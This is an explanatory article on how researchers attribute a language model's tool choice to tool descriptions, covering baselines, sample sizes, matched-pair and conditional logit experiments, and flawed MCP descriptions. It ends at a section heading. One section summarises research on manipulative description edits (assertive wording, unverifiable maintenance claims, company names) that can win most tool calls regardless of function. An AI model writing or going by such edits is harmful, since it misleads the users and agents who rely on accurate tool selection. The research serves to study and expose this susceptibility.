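# How Researchers Attribute a Language Model's Tool Choice to Tool Descriptions

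## How a tool description reaches the model, and what it means for it to cause a choice

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model use outside programs to do things like look up the weather, query a database or send an email. The model only produces text. The application around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a natural-language description and a parameter schema (the structured list of arguments the tool takes). When the model writes a call in an agreed format, the application runs the program and adds the result to the conversation.

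The description is the part of the list that developers write most freely. It explains in a sentence or a few paragraphs what the tool does and when to use it. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". That advice on writing tools well doesn't show whether the description caused any particular call, or whether the model would have made the same call from the user's request and the tool's name alone.

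A developer whose model keeps calling the wrong tool needs to know which text to change. Tool makers also have a commercial interest in which text affects the choice, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting applications to independently built tools, can present a model with many near-duplicates. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named `send_email` in a collection drawn from five MCP registries. If a few words in a description win calls from competitors, some tool makers will add them.

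### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the prompt format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows the full path a tool description takes to the model. In the guide's example, the application offers three tools: one finds the user's location, one gets the current weather in a place, and one gets the current weather for a list of places. The application supplies the tool definitions as structured data, and software writes them into the prompt as ordinary text, in a syntax close to TypeScript. The description of `get_current_weather`, "Gets the current weather in the provided location", becomes a comment directly above the line that declares the function. The `location` argument has its own comment inside the declaration. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco comes after the tool definitions.

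Other interfaces format tool definitions differently. Anthropic's interface builds a special system prompt (instruction text that precedes the conversation) containing the definitions in JSON, a common format for structured data. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's commercial interface inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, and bills them as input. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes a software library that can build the definition from a Python function, using a parser that ignores the function's code. Models generally receive only a tool's metadata, so researchers can easily run experiments that change the description without changing the tool.

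Some systems search for relevant tools before the model chooses one. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, which retrieves a short list of tools matching the request from a large database, inserts their metadata into the prompt, and then has the model pick one. OpenAI's recent models can likewise search for tools and load them when needed. A tool's description can therefore keep it out of the prompt, so that the model never considers it. An experiment that gives the model a fixed tool list measures only how the model chooses from that list.

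In OpenAI's example, the model first writes in its reasoning that it needs `get_current_weather`. It then writes a message header addressed to that function, sets the `location` argument to "San Francisco", and writes a special marker that stops generation. The application runs the function, adds the temperature to the conversation and starts the model again.

### From prompt text to a tool name

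A model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns attention weights that sum to one across that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

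In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the tool list precedes the request, as in the harmony format, the hidden states of a description's tokens can't depend on what the user asked. The model can match the request to a description only at the request's tokens or later ones. The last prompt token, called the decision token, matters most here because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that token's final hidden state.

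Models differ in how much of the choice happens at the decision token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. Qwen3 opens every tool call with a dedicated token, so whether it calls a tool depends on whether that token ranks first at the decision token. Which tool it calls is a separate question, and the tool's name comes a few tokens later. A model that reasons first, such as gpt-oss, may write hundreds of tokens before the call. A tool description can then influence the call through the reasoning, where the model copies or paraphrases the description and bases the call on that text.

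At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and keep very small numbers manageable. Probability and log-probability can rank effects differently. A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.72 lowers the log-probability by about 0.11, while a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it by 0.69, though the second change hardly ever alters what the model does.

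### The description effect and its alternatives

To claim that a description caused a choice is to compare the choice with what would have happened under some other text. Written out for tool i, whose description is d:

description effect = P(call tool i | description d) − P(call tool i | alternative d′)

Everything else stays the same on both sides: the request, the tool's name and schema, its position in the list, the other tools, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Evaluating the formula requires specifying d′, and changing d′ changes the question being answered.

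Deleting the whole tool is the crudest comparison, and it shows very little about the description. The model can hardly call by name a tool that isn't there, so the second term, the call rate without the tool, is practically zero. The "effect" is then just the rate at which the model called the tool before it was deleted. A tool with a useless description would score as well as a tool with a brilliant one, as long as the model called both equally often.

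Blanking only the description is much better, because the name and schema remain and the difference shows what the description added to them. In the weather example, the name and schema still provide a lot of information, since the prompt without the comment line contains `get_current_weather`, an argument called `location`, and that argument's own comment about cities and states. But blanking the description also shortens the prompt, and a tool without a description may look broken or unusual next to tools that have one. Gong and colleagues encountered the length problem when they removed the block that defines the tool from their prompts. As a control, they replaced the block with other text of the same length. The result fell between those for the full prompt and the bare removal, so part of the removal's effect came from length alone.

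A neutral paraphrase changes a description's wording but keeps its meaning. If the call rate changes, the model is responding to wording. If it doesn't, the content may still matter a great deal, since both versions contain it. Replacing the description with another tool's changes the content while keeping the text fluent and normal-looking. However, the new description may contradict the tool's name, as when a tool called `get_current_weather` has a description about currency conversion, which developers rarely write. Blankenstein and colleagues use several of these alternatives, including replacing the description with random text and swapping descriptions between the most-chosen and least-chosen tools in a group. The swap edits two tools at once, so its result can't be attributed to either edit alone.

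*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives a real example of how much the alternative matters. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about molecules, along with tools that could compute the answers, and described the same tools in three different ways. The table shows the share of runs in which each model called a tool at least once, averaged over five wordings of the question.

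| Model | First description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For Microsoft's Phi-4, the second description raises the rate of tool calls by 44 percentage points compared with the first description and by 30 compared with the third, so stating the size of the effect is incomplete without naming the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B already called tools in 89% of runs under the first description, so no rewording could have raised its rate by more than 11 points.

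These figures count calls to any tool, but a description can also affect which tool the model calls. The probability of calling tool i is the probability of calling any tool multiplied by the probability that the call goes to tool i. Li and colleagues measure the second factor by offering the model several tools that could all serve the request and dropping the few trials in which it calls none. Some interfaces let a researcher fix the first factor by requiring a call, but on Claude models this also skips the reasoning that normally precedes a call, and Anthropic's newest models do not support the setting.

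Descriptions can also discourage calls. Gong and colleagues measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to start a tool call on coding tasks, with and without the block that defines the tool. For neutral requests, removing the block raised the probability from 0.85 to 0.95. For requests that asked only for analysis, removing it raised the probability from 0.004 to 0.41. In that setup, the tool's definition mainly made the model more selective. The block contains more than the description, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this effect came from the description, but it is a reason to look for descriptions that discourage calls as well as those that attract them.

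### The tool's own text and its rivals' text

A tool can lose calls solely because another tool's description changed. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model two tools with the same function and arguments, and edited the description of only one. Some of the edits led the model to choose the edited tool for most of its calls.

This requires a second quantity, the change in the probability of calling tool i when the description of another tool j changes. When a model always calls exactly one of two tools, an edit that raises the probability of calling one lowers the probability of calling the other by the same amount. This no longer holds when there are more tools or the model can answer directly, because an edit to tool j might take calls from tool i, from a third tool, or from cases where the model would have called no tool.

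The effect of a tool's description therefore depends on the other tools in the list. A model may usually choose a weather tool with a generic description when it is the only one in the prompt, but rarely when another weather tool has a more specific description. Deleting the description of a tool with no competitors can likewise have almost no effect, because the model has no other suitable tool to choose.

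### Other things that could have caused the call

The user's request is the most obvious rival cause. Gong and colleagues built pairs of coding prompts that differ only in whether the user asks the model to "write" or "discuss" a piece of code. For Qwen3-8B, they kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb switched the model between calling a tool and answering in text. Because they selected pairs for this effect, the result doesn't estimate how often verbs matter in general, but it shows that one word of the request can decide the call when all the text about the tool stays the same. Less obvious parts of the wording matter too. On Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B used tools in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. Most of that gap disappeared once they removed the clause about how to format the answer.

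Instructions elsewhere in the prompt also affect whether the model calls a tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a line in the system prompt asking Claude to investigate with tools before responding increases tool use, and a line asking it to use its judgment keeps it conservative about calling tools.

The rest of a tool's metadata also affects the choice. Li and colleagues compared two email tools that differed only in the name of one argument, `to` or `recipient_id`. Across five models, the tool with `recipient_id` got between 1% and 10% of the calls. If the tools had also had different descriptions, as real email tools do, a researcher could easily have attributed that gap to the descriptions. Tool names had weaker and less consistent effects in the same experiments. Position matters too. Several models favour the first tool in the list, and when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski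 moved the description into the system message, some call rates changed by up to a half.

Training is the hardest of these to isolate, because no edit to the prompt removes its influence. A model that met one provider's tool many times in its training data may call that tool whatever the description contains. Training on a call format can also lead a model to start a call when it has no tools. When Gong and colleagues cut the prompt down to the user's request and the template that shows how to format a call, with no tool defined, Qwen3-8B still opened a call with a probability close to one. Prompt edits reveal such habits only indirectly, through the calls the model still makes after the edit.

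### Average effects and single calls

In an invented example, a researcher sends a model the same weather request many times, and the model calls a weather tool with probability 0.80. When the researcher blanks the tool's description and changes nothing else, the probability falls to 0.72. The description effect against a blank is the difference, 0.08.

That number describes one request. A developer choosing between two texts wants the average effect over many requests. An average of 0.08 could come from a small effect on every request, a decisive effect on one request in twelve and none on the rest, or large effects in both directions that mostly cancel. The effect of tool metadata can reverse between requests. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Plus favoured a tool with separate fields for a repository's owner and name when the request gave the two separately, and a tool with a single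 combined field when the request gave them as one path.

Single-call attribution means determining whether a tool's description caused one particular call, such as a call to the weather tool at 10:14 this morning. Statisticians treat this kind of question as separate from predicting the effects of an intervention. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes what an intervention is likely to do from whether an earlier exposure caused an outcome already observed. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) makes the same distinction and uses the word "attribution" only for the second question.

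*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out the standard definitions for the backward-looking question in general terms. Applied to tools, the probability of necessity is the chance that, when the description was present and the model made the call, it would not have made the call without the description. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when there was no description and no call, adding the description would have produced a call.

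Call rates alone can only put bounds on these probabilities. Suppose the researcher could run the invented example on 100 random draws, using each draw once with the description and once without. The model makes 80 calls with it and 72 without it. If every draw that gives a call without the description also gives one with it, then 72 of the 80 calls would have happened anyway, and the other 8, or 10%, needed the description. At the other extreme, all 28 draws that give no call without the description give one with it. Then 28 of the 80 calls, or 35%, needed the description, and it prevented a call on 20 other draws. So for any one call in this example, the probability that the description was necessary is between 0.10 and 0.35. The same arithmetic puts the probability of sufficiency between 0.29 and 1, a range too wide to be much use.

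A researcher who controls the sampling can do better by replaying the specific call with the same random draws and a different description. If the model always takes its most probable token, the replay needs no random draws and shows whether the model still makes the call after the edit. With random sampling, the result depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, which is a somewhat arbitrary basis for a causal claim.

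Necessity also fails as a test whenever two parts of the prompt carry the same information. Suppose a model would call `get_current_weather` based on either its name or its description. If a researcher blanks the description, the model still calls the tool. It also does so if the researcher renames the tool `tool_7` but keeps the description. It stops only when the tool is renamed and the description is blanked. Either text was sufficient on its own, so neither was necessary. A researcher who only blanked the description might wrongly conclude that the model ignores descriptions. The safer conclusion is that the model didn't need the description given everything else in the prompt.

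Research on model internals uses "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely. Gong and colleagues call an internal vector necessary and sufficient because removing or adding it shifts the model's raw score for the call-opening token by about the full gap between prompts that lead to calls and prompts that don't. Their claim is about a vector at one layer and doesn't imply that a tool description was necessary.

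### How many samples the comparison needs

Researchers usually estimate call probabilities by running the model repeatedly and counting, and the counts are noisy. For two independent sets of n runs, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

In the invented example, p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.72. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error is about 0.06, and a 95% interval around an observed difference of 0.08 runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.20, so the researcher can't rule out zero effect. With about 220 runs per condition, the interval around the same observed difference would just barely exclude zero. That is still too few runs, because the observed difference varies by chance and the experiment would miss a real effect of 0.08 about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about 440 runs per condition, or 880 in all, to compare one description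 of one tool with one alternative.

The choice of which requests to run also depends on the claim. Running a single request four hundred times gives a precise estimate of the effect for that request, but no information about others. Estimating an average effect requires many requests, and running forty requests ten times each gives less information about requests in general than running four hundred different requests.

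If an open-weight model doesn't reason before it calls a tool, a researcher can read the probabilities directly from its output instead of sampling. In other cases, paired runs can reduce the number of samples needed. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context, replays an agent twice from the same saved state, with a single setting changed in one replay. The two replays share random seeds, so much of the noise cancels. The same design would work for tool descriptions.

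Turning off random sampling does not always make a model's answers repeatable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski always took the most probable token, but when they repeated whole blocks of runs in batches, up to 7% of the answers changed in three blocks of multiple-choice questions, and 49% changed in a block of questions about financial tables. A researcher who replays a call once with an edited description and gets a different result should replay the unedited call a few times before attributing the change to the edit.

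## Experiments that change one of two matching tools

The most direct way to measure how a description affects tool choice is to offer the model two tools that do the same job and take the same arguments, edit one tool's description, and count how often the model calls each. Either tool can serve the request, so neither choice is an error and usefulness can't explain a preference. A steady preference for the edited tool must come from the edit or from the order in which the tools are listed. To control for order, researchers run each request twice, once with the edited tool listed first and once with it listed second.

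The matched-pair design puts both descriptions in the same prompt, whereas the description effect defined earlier compares one tool under two descriptions in separate prompts. Two identical tools should get equal shares of the calls when the researcher averages over both orders. The edited tool's gain over an equal share is therefore its description effect when the list also contains the unedited copy.

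### Two identical tools

Faghih and colleagues adapted their test cases from the simplest items in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool-calling tasks. Each of these items pairs a single request with one tool that can fulfill it. They made two test cases from each item by adding a second tool with the same interface and an edited description, placed after the original tool in one case and before it in the other.

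They then computed a "correct usage rate" for each tool. A test case counts for a tool if the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never calls it with wrong ones. A case can count for both tools or for neither, so the two rates don't have to add up to 100%.

As a control, they also gave the models two tools with the same description. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first-listed tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Because the tools differed only in position, a researcher who always listed the edited tool first could have reported an almost sixfold effect for an edit that did nothing. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that some models favour earlier-listed tools, while others fixate on one provider.

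Averaged over both orders, each identical tool gets 46.9%, which is the fair baseline for GPT-4.1 in this setup.

### Edits that win calls

On their conference poster, Faghih and colleagues list eight kinds of edit:

- assertive wording
- a claim that the tool is actively maintained
- a usage example
- the name of a well-known company
- numbers
- a change of length
- a professional or casual tone
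- text in other languages

Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single type of edit, leading GPT-4.1 to choose the edited tool up to seven times as often as the original. Claims of active maintenance also worked well, and mentioning a company such as OpenAI or Google reliably made models choose the tool more often. Descriptions that combined several edits did best overall. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, used tools with the best edited descriptions more than ten times as often as those with the original descriptions.

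Most of these edits add no information about what the tool does. A maintenance claim is relevant to a choice between two tools, but the model cannot check it, and both tools in these tests had the same function. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text unrelated to function can determine which of two such tools a model chooses. It is much weaker evidence about the part of a description that states the tool's purpose, because both descriptions in each pair contained that part.

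A ratio of ten also sounds larger than the change in call probability behind it. In GPT-4.1's control, the two tools together were called in 93.8% of cases. If that total stays the same, a tenfold gap means the edited tool is called in about 85% of cases and the original in 8.5%. The edit has then added 38 percentage points to the baseline of 46.9%. That is a big effect, but no edit could have added more than about 53 points, while the ratio has no upper limit and grows quickly as the less-used tool's rate nears zero.

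*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, covers 17 models. An earlier version from May, under a different title, covered ten. For the wider comparison, the researchers took the most effective edit of each kind, added the combined edit, and tested the edited descriptions against one another instead of against the original. Assertive wording and the combined edit performed best across the 17 models. The models differed more in their response to maintenance claims, which worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models that reason before answering remained susceptible, much like ordinary instruction-following models.

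### One field at a time

Real tools with the same function rarely differ only in their descriptions. Li and colleagues extended the matched-pair design to the four pieces of text a model sees about an MCP tool: the server's name, the tool's name, the description and the parameter schema. In each comparison, the model chooses from a list of two, three or five tools that differ in one of these and match in the other three.

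The October 2026 study covers five tasks. For each task, the researchers looked at how published MCP tools define their arguments and picked a more common form and a less common one.

| Task | Less common schema | More common schema |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | `to`, `subject`, `body` |
| Get the weather | `input` | `location` |
| Create an issue on GitHub | one dictionary, `params_dict` | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` |
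| Place an order | one object, `create_order_requests` | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | `repository` | `owner`, `repo` |

They chose each task's two server names and two tool names in the same way. For descriptions, they compared a short statement of the tool's function, such as "Send a new email.", with a longer text that also explains the parameters and sometimes the return value.

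Each task has 50 requests, which GPT-5.6 wrote and the researchers checked. No request names a server or tool. In a three-tool list, one or two tools have the version under test, which makes six possible assignments. The researchers ran every request once under each assignment, which gave 300 trials per model for each field. They rotated the tool order so that each tool appeared equally often in each position. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning turned off, or set to its minimum for Gemini. The researchers did not execute any tools, so the results concern only selection.

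### The conditional logit model

With three or five tools and a strong order preference, raw selection rates are hard to read. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices from a list:

P(model picks the tool in position i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has the tested version (the longer description, say) and 0 if it has the other. The coefficient β measures the tested version's effect on the choice, and each γᵢ measures the effect of position i compared with the last position, whose γ is zero. The sum in the denominator covers every tool in the list, so the probabilities add up to one. The other three fields are the same for every tool and cancel out.

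For GPT-5.4 mini on the email task with three tools, for example, β for the longer description is 1.37. Since exp(1.37) is about 3.9, the fitted model predicts that a tool with the longer description is 3.9 times as likely to be called as a tool with the short one, if position gives neither an advantage. In a list with one longer description and two short ones, the tool with the longer description would get 3.9/(3.9 + 1 + 1), or 66% of the calls, compared with 33% if the description made no difference.

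A strong order preference reduces the measured effect of a description on selection rates. Suppose a model has this β of 1.37 and prefers the first of two tools by 5.9 to 1, the ratio in GPT-4.1's control. The tool with the longer description then gets 96% of the calls when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, an average of 68%. Without the order preference, it would get 80%. Testing both orders removes the bias in favour of one tool, but averaging the two rates still understates the description's effect.

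Sometimes position alone determines the choice. With two tools on the order-placing task, Claude picked the first one in every trial that varied a name or the description, and Qwen did so whichever field varied. The fitted β for the description is then zero or close to it, but the data can't distinguish a description with no effect from one whose effect was too weak to overcome position. Either way, a developer's edit to the description won't win calls in that exact list.

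A model that picks the same version every time creates the opposite problem, because no finite β fits its choices. Gemini and Qwen did this on the issue-creating task, where they always chose a tool with separate fields. Some of the study's largest coefficients, such as 16.23 for GPT on that task, come from choices almost this one-sided, so they shouldn't be read as precise multipliers.

### What the four fields did

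The researchers split the code-change task in two, according to how the request names the repository, so the five tasks and five models give 30 combinations of task and model. The table shows how many combinations with three tools have a 95% interval around β that excludes zero. A positive β means the model favours the more common form or, for descriptions, the longer one.

| Field | Interval excludes zero | Positive among these |
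|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 6 |

Totals under 30 leave out combinations with no finite estimate. Among estimates whose intervals exclude zero, the median size is 3.82 for schemas and 1.72 for descriptions, or multipliers of about 46 and 5.6. If anything, the schema median understates the typical effect, because four of the seven combinations it leaves out have very large but imprecise positive estimates, and in two more the model always chose the common schema. The description median overstates the typical effect, because seven of the nine estimates it leaves out lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

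Longer descriptions never clearly hurt a tool in these pooled results. They helped with all five models on the weather and issue-creating tasks, three on the email task, and two on the order-placing task.

These particular schema edits moved more calls than these particular description edits, but the data don't show that schemas matter more than descriptions in general. The description edit was mild, since even the short version stated the tool's function, and no version left the text blank or made it misleading. Some of the schema edits were severe. On the issue-creating task, for example, the less common schema is a dictionary that doesn't list its fields.

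The longer description may have helped partly by making up for a poor schema. Whenever Li and colleagues varied the description, they gave every tool the less common schema. On the issue-creating task, the model could learn what to put in the dictionary only from the longer description. On the weather task, the longer description specified that the uninformative argument `input` meant a city name. These are the only two tasks on which the longer description helped every model. The effect could be smaller for a tool whose arguments already have clear names.

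A further experiment on the email task varied all four fields at once between two tools, in every combination and both orders, for 1,600 trials per model. The schema still had the largest coefficient for four of the five models, though Claude's estimates were imprecise. For Qwen, the description had the largest coefficient, at 3.40 compared with 2.79 for the schema. The order of the tools mattered less than when only one field differed. Tools that differ in several ways are closer to what an MCP user has installed, so order may affect fewer real choices than the single-field comparisons suggest.

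### When the other tools have the longer description too

The conditional logit model assumes that the ratio between two tools' chances of being chosen depends only on those two tools. If a tool with a longer description is 3.9 times as likely to be chosen as one with a short description, that ratio should hold whatever other tools are in the list. Li and colleagues could check this because longer descriptions were a minority in some of their lists and a majority in others.

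The assumption fails for descriptions, because the effect of a longer description depended on how many tools had one. On the email task with three tools, Gemini's β was 3.50 when one tool had the longer description, a multiplier of about 33. When two tools had it, β was −1.83, and Gemini preferred the tool with the shorter description. The pooled estimate of 0.55 averages these two strong, opposite effects. Between the same two conditions, GPT's coefficient fell from 2.17 to 0.35, and DeepSeek's fell from 3.86 to zero. All three models showed the same pattern in the five-tool lists, with smaller numbers. Claude showed no clear description effect in any of these lists.

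Gemini's reversal seems to come at least partly from a preference for whichever tool stands out. If models generally behave this way, a matched pair tests an edit under favourable conditions, because no other tool in the list has that edit. A developer who adds parameter explanations to a description may get more calls at first, then lose the advantage once competitors do the same. Schema effects held up much better, staying positive whether the common form was in the minority or the majority.

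### One renamed parameter

The clearest single result in the study is the one already described, in which Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` argument `recipient_id` and the tool lost nearly all its calls to an otherwise identical rival. Other new names did far less damage:

| Change | Renamed tool's share of calls, across five models |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1.0% to 10.0% |
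| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35.2% to 51.0% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 45.5% to 54.6% |

The tool still competed well with `receiver` in its schema, although that word appeared in none of the requests. This is evidence against the explanation that models match words in the schema to words in the request. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like the name of an internal identifier, such as an account number, while the requests supply an email address. If so, the model avoids the tool because it appears to need information that the user hasn't given.

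A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added the same short description of each field to both tools' schemas. The share of calls that went to the tool with `to` fell from between 89.8% and 99.0% to between 50.0% and 60.0%, so the field's name hardly mattered once the descriptions matched.

The effect of a parameter name therefore depends on what other text is available. A developer who tested the rename on tools with good field descriptions would correctly conclude that parameter names are unimportant for those tools, but without such descriptions, one name can make a tool lose nearly all its calls.

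The remedy did not carry over to the order-placing task. There, one tool had separate fields for customer, item and quantity, and the other put the same three fields inside a single object. Adding descriptions to the fields inside the object made some models choose that tool more often and others less often. The descriptions probably had nothing to correct, because the field names were already clear ("Numeric customer ID" adds little to `customer_id`) and the object itself got no description.

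### Flawed descriptions in published MCP servers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary bad writing in *From Docs to Descriptions*, whereas the edits so far were either promotional or a choice between two reasonable texts. They collected 10,831 MCP servers and had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. From this they identified 18 kinds of flaw and sorted them into four dimensions: accuracy, functionality (whether the text says clearly what the tool does and when to use it), completeness and conciseness. They counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 in which it didn't say what the tool returns.

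To find out which flaws affect selection, the researchers had a language model write descriptions for ten types of server. Each description was good or poor on one dimension, and the code stayed the same. They gave every tool a random identifier so that names couldn't influence the choice. Each server type got 100 requests at ten levels of detail, from "Read file." to a full account of the problem with an exact file path. gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose the tools.

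| Dimension | Selection rate, good text | Selection rate, poor text | Difference in points | Difference, briefest requests | Difference, most detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A clear statement of purpose matters most when the request is brief, while details about parameters and return values matter more when the request includes matching details. The average effect of a description edit therefore depends on the mix of requests, and testing with only short prompts would underestimate the value of a complete description.

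The model never sees a tool's code, so it can't tell whether a description is accurate. The 8.8-point difference for accuracy must therefore come from a visible difference between the accurate and inaccurate descriptions, perhaps more specific statements about parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions overlap, since adding a missing parameter description can improve both accuracy and completeness.

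The conciseness effect may be noise. Wang and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, but with 1,000 requests per condition, the difference between 10.6% and 9.1% is about 1.1 standard errors by the formula given earlier. The other three differences are at least four standard errors from zero. The paper also doesn't report balancing tool positions, which is a weakness because order strongly affected other models in these designs.

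In a second experiment, closer to a real market, Wang and colleagues formed ten groups of five published servers with equivalent functions, such as managing files, and rewrote the description of one server in each group to correct problems in all four dimensions. The rewritten server received 72% of the selections on average, ranging from 65% to 81% across the groups. They compare this with the 20% each server would get if the model chose at random.

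The right baseline for measuring the effect of a description is the same server's share of calls with its original text, not random choice. The five servers differed in more than their descriptions, and the one whose description the researchers rewrote may already have been getting more or less than a fifth of the calls. An advantage this large in all ten groups is unlikely to come entirely from happening to pick servers that the model already favored, but the 52-point figure doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting.

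### From near-twins to ordinary calls

With balanced positions and a fair baseline, a matched pair gives sound causal evidence that, on average over a set of requests, one text leads to more calls than another when the tools are otherwise nearly equal. Explaining one particular call is harder, even within the experiment. With the tenfold edit, the edited tool received 85% of calls, against 47% for an identical twin. By the same reasoning as in the weather example, the edit was necessary for between 45% and 62% of the calls that the edited tool received. The rest would have gone to that tool anyway, and the counts can't show which calls depended on the edit.

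Most calls outside an experiment resemble this setup even less, because the list often contains only one suitable tool. An edit that gets a tool ten calls for every one its matching tool receives could have no effect on the probability of a call when the matching tool is absent.

Li and colleagues gave models two email tools that were the same except that one had an additional optional field, `cc`, for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the tool with the field got between 45.0% and 63.1% of the calls, and the models chose whichever tool came first in at least 81% of trials. When the request asked for a copy to a named address, which only the tool with `cc` could send, all five models called that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second, so the difference in what the tools could do overrode the preference for position.

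The test shows that poor metadata can make a model less likely to call a tool even when no other tool fits the task. When the tool with the `cc` field also used the name `recipient_id`, Gemini and Qwen still called it every time. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek called it in only 53.0% to 67.4% of trials, and in the rest they called the tool that couldn't send the copy. The difference was in the schema, and the researchers didn't change the descriptions, so the test doesn't measure how much a description matters when only one tool fits.

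## Experiments that scramble, swap or plant tool text

Tools on a real marketplace differ in their names, descriptions and arguments. A model may call one tool more often because of any of these differences, or because of what it learned about the tool in training. To separate these causes, researchers have replaced one kind of text with nonsense, swapped text between tools, and added tools with a known flaw to the list the model chooses from.

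### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. GPT-4 helped remove tools that didn't belong and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five tools could serve. The researchers then checked the groups and requests by hand.

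Each model reasoned briefly and made at most one call. To balance position, the researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list each time from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, A and so on. Every tool came first once per request, and each group got 500 runs. Rotation still left B directly after A in four of the five lists. When the researchers tried random orders on GPT-3.5 instead, no tool's share of the calls moved by more than about ten percentage points.

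With five tools, a researcher needs a single number for how much the shares change. Blankenstein and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of calls that would have to move to other tools to turn one distribution into the other. In this invented example, two different edits reduce tool A's share of the calls:

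| Tool | Before | After first edit | After second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Both edits move the distribution by ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, although the first sends A's calls to E and the second sends them to B. The distance measures only the size of the change, so a researcher has to look at the individual shares to see where the calls went.

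The same formula can measure how uneven the shares are by comparing them with an equal split of 0.20 each. For the "before" column, that distance is 0.30. Across the seven models in the main comparison, the average distance from an equal split ranged from 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.370 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek had the weakest preferences between tools but the strongest between list positions, at 0.504. Models relied more on position in groups where no tool clearly dominated.

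### Predicting which tools win

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features that popular tools share. For each of the 50 tools, they computed seven features, including the length of its description, its number of parameters, its age, its count of promotional words, and how similar its descriptions are to the requests. They then used these features to predict each model's selection rates.

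Similarity between the requests and the tool's description predicted the selection rate best, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. These calculations used existing text, so they can't show that similarity caused the calls. A provider who writes a description close to what users ask for may also choose a clear name and simple arguments, and the regression had no feature for either.

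The regression also explained little of the variation in selection rates. R², the share it explained, ranged from 0.143 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.387 for ToolLLaMA, an older model trained for tool use. Fitting seven features of pure noise to 50 tools gives an expected R² of 7/49, also 0.143, so for GPT-4.1 mini the regression explained no more than chance would. The researchers also tried random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships, but these often predicted worse than guessing the average.

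### Scrambling and swapping

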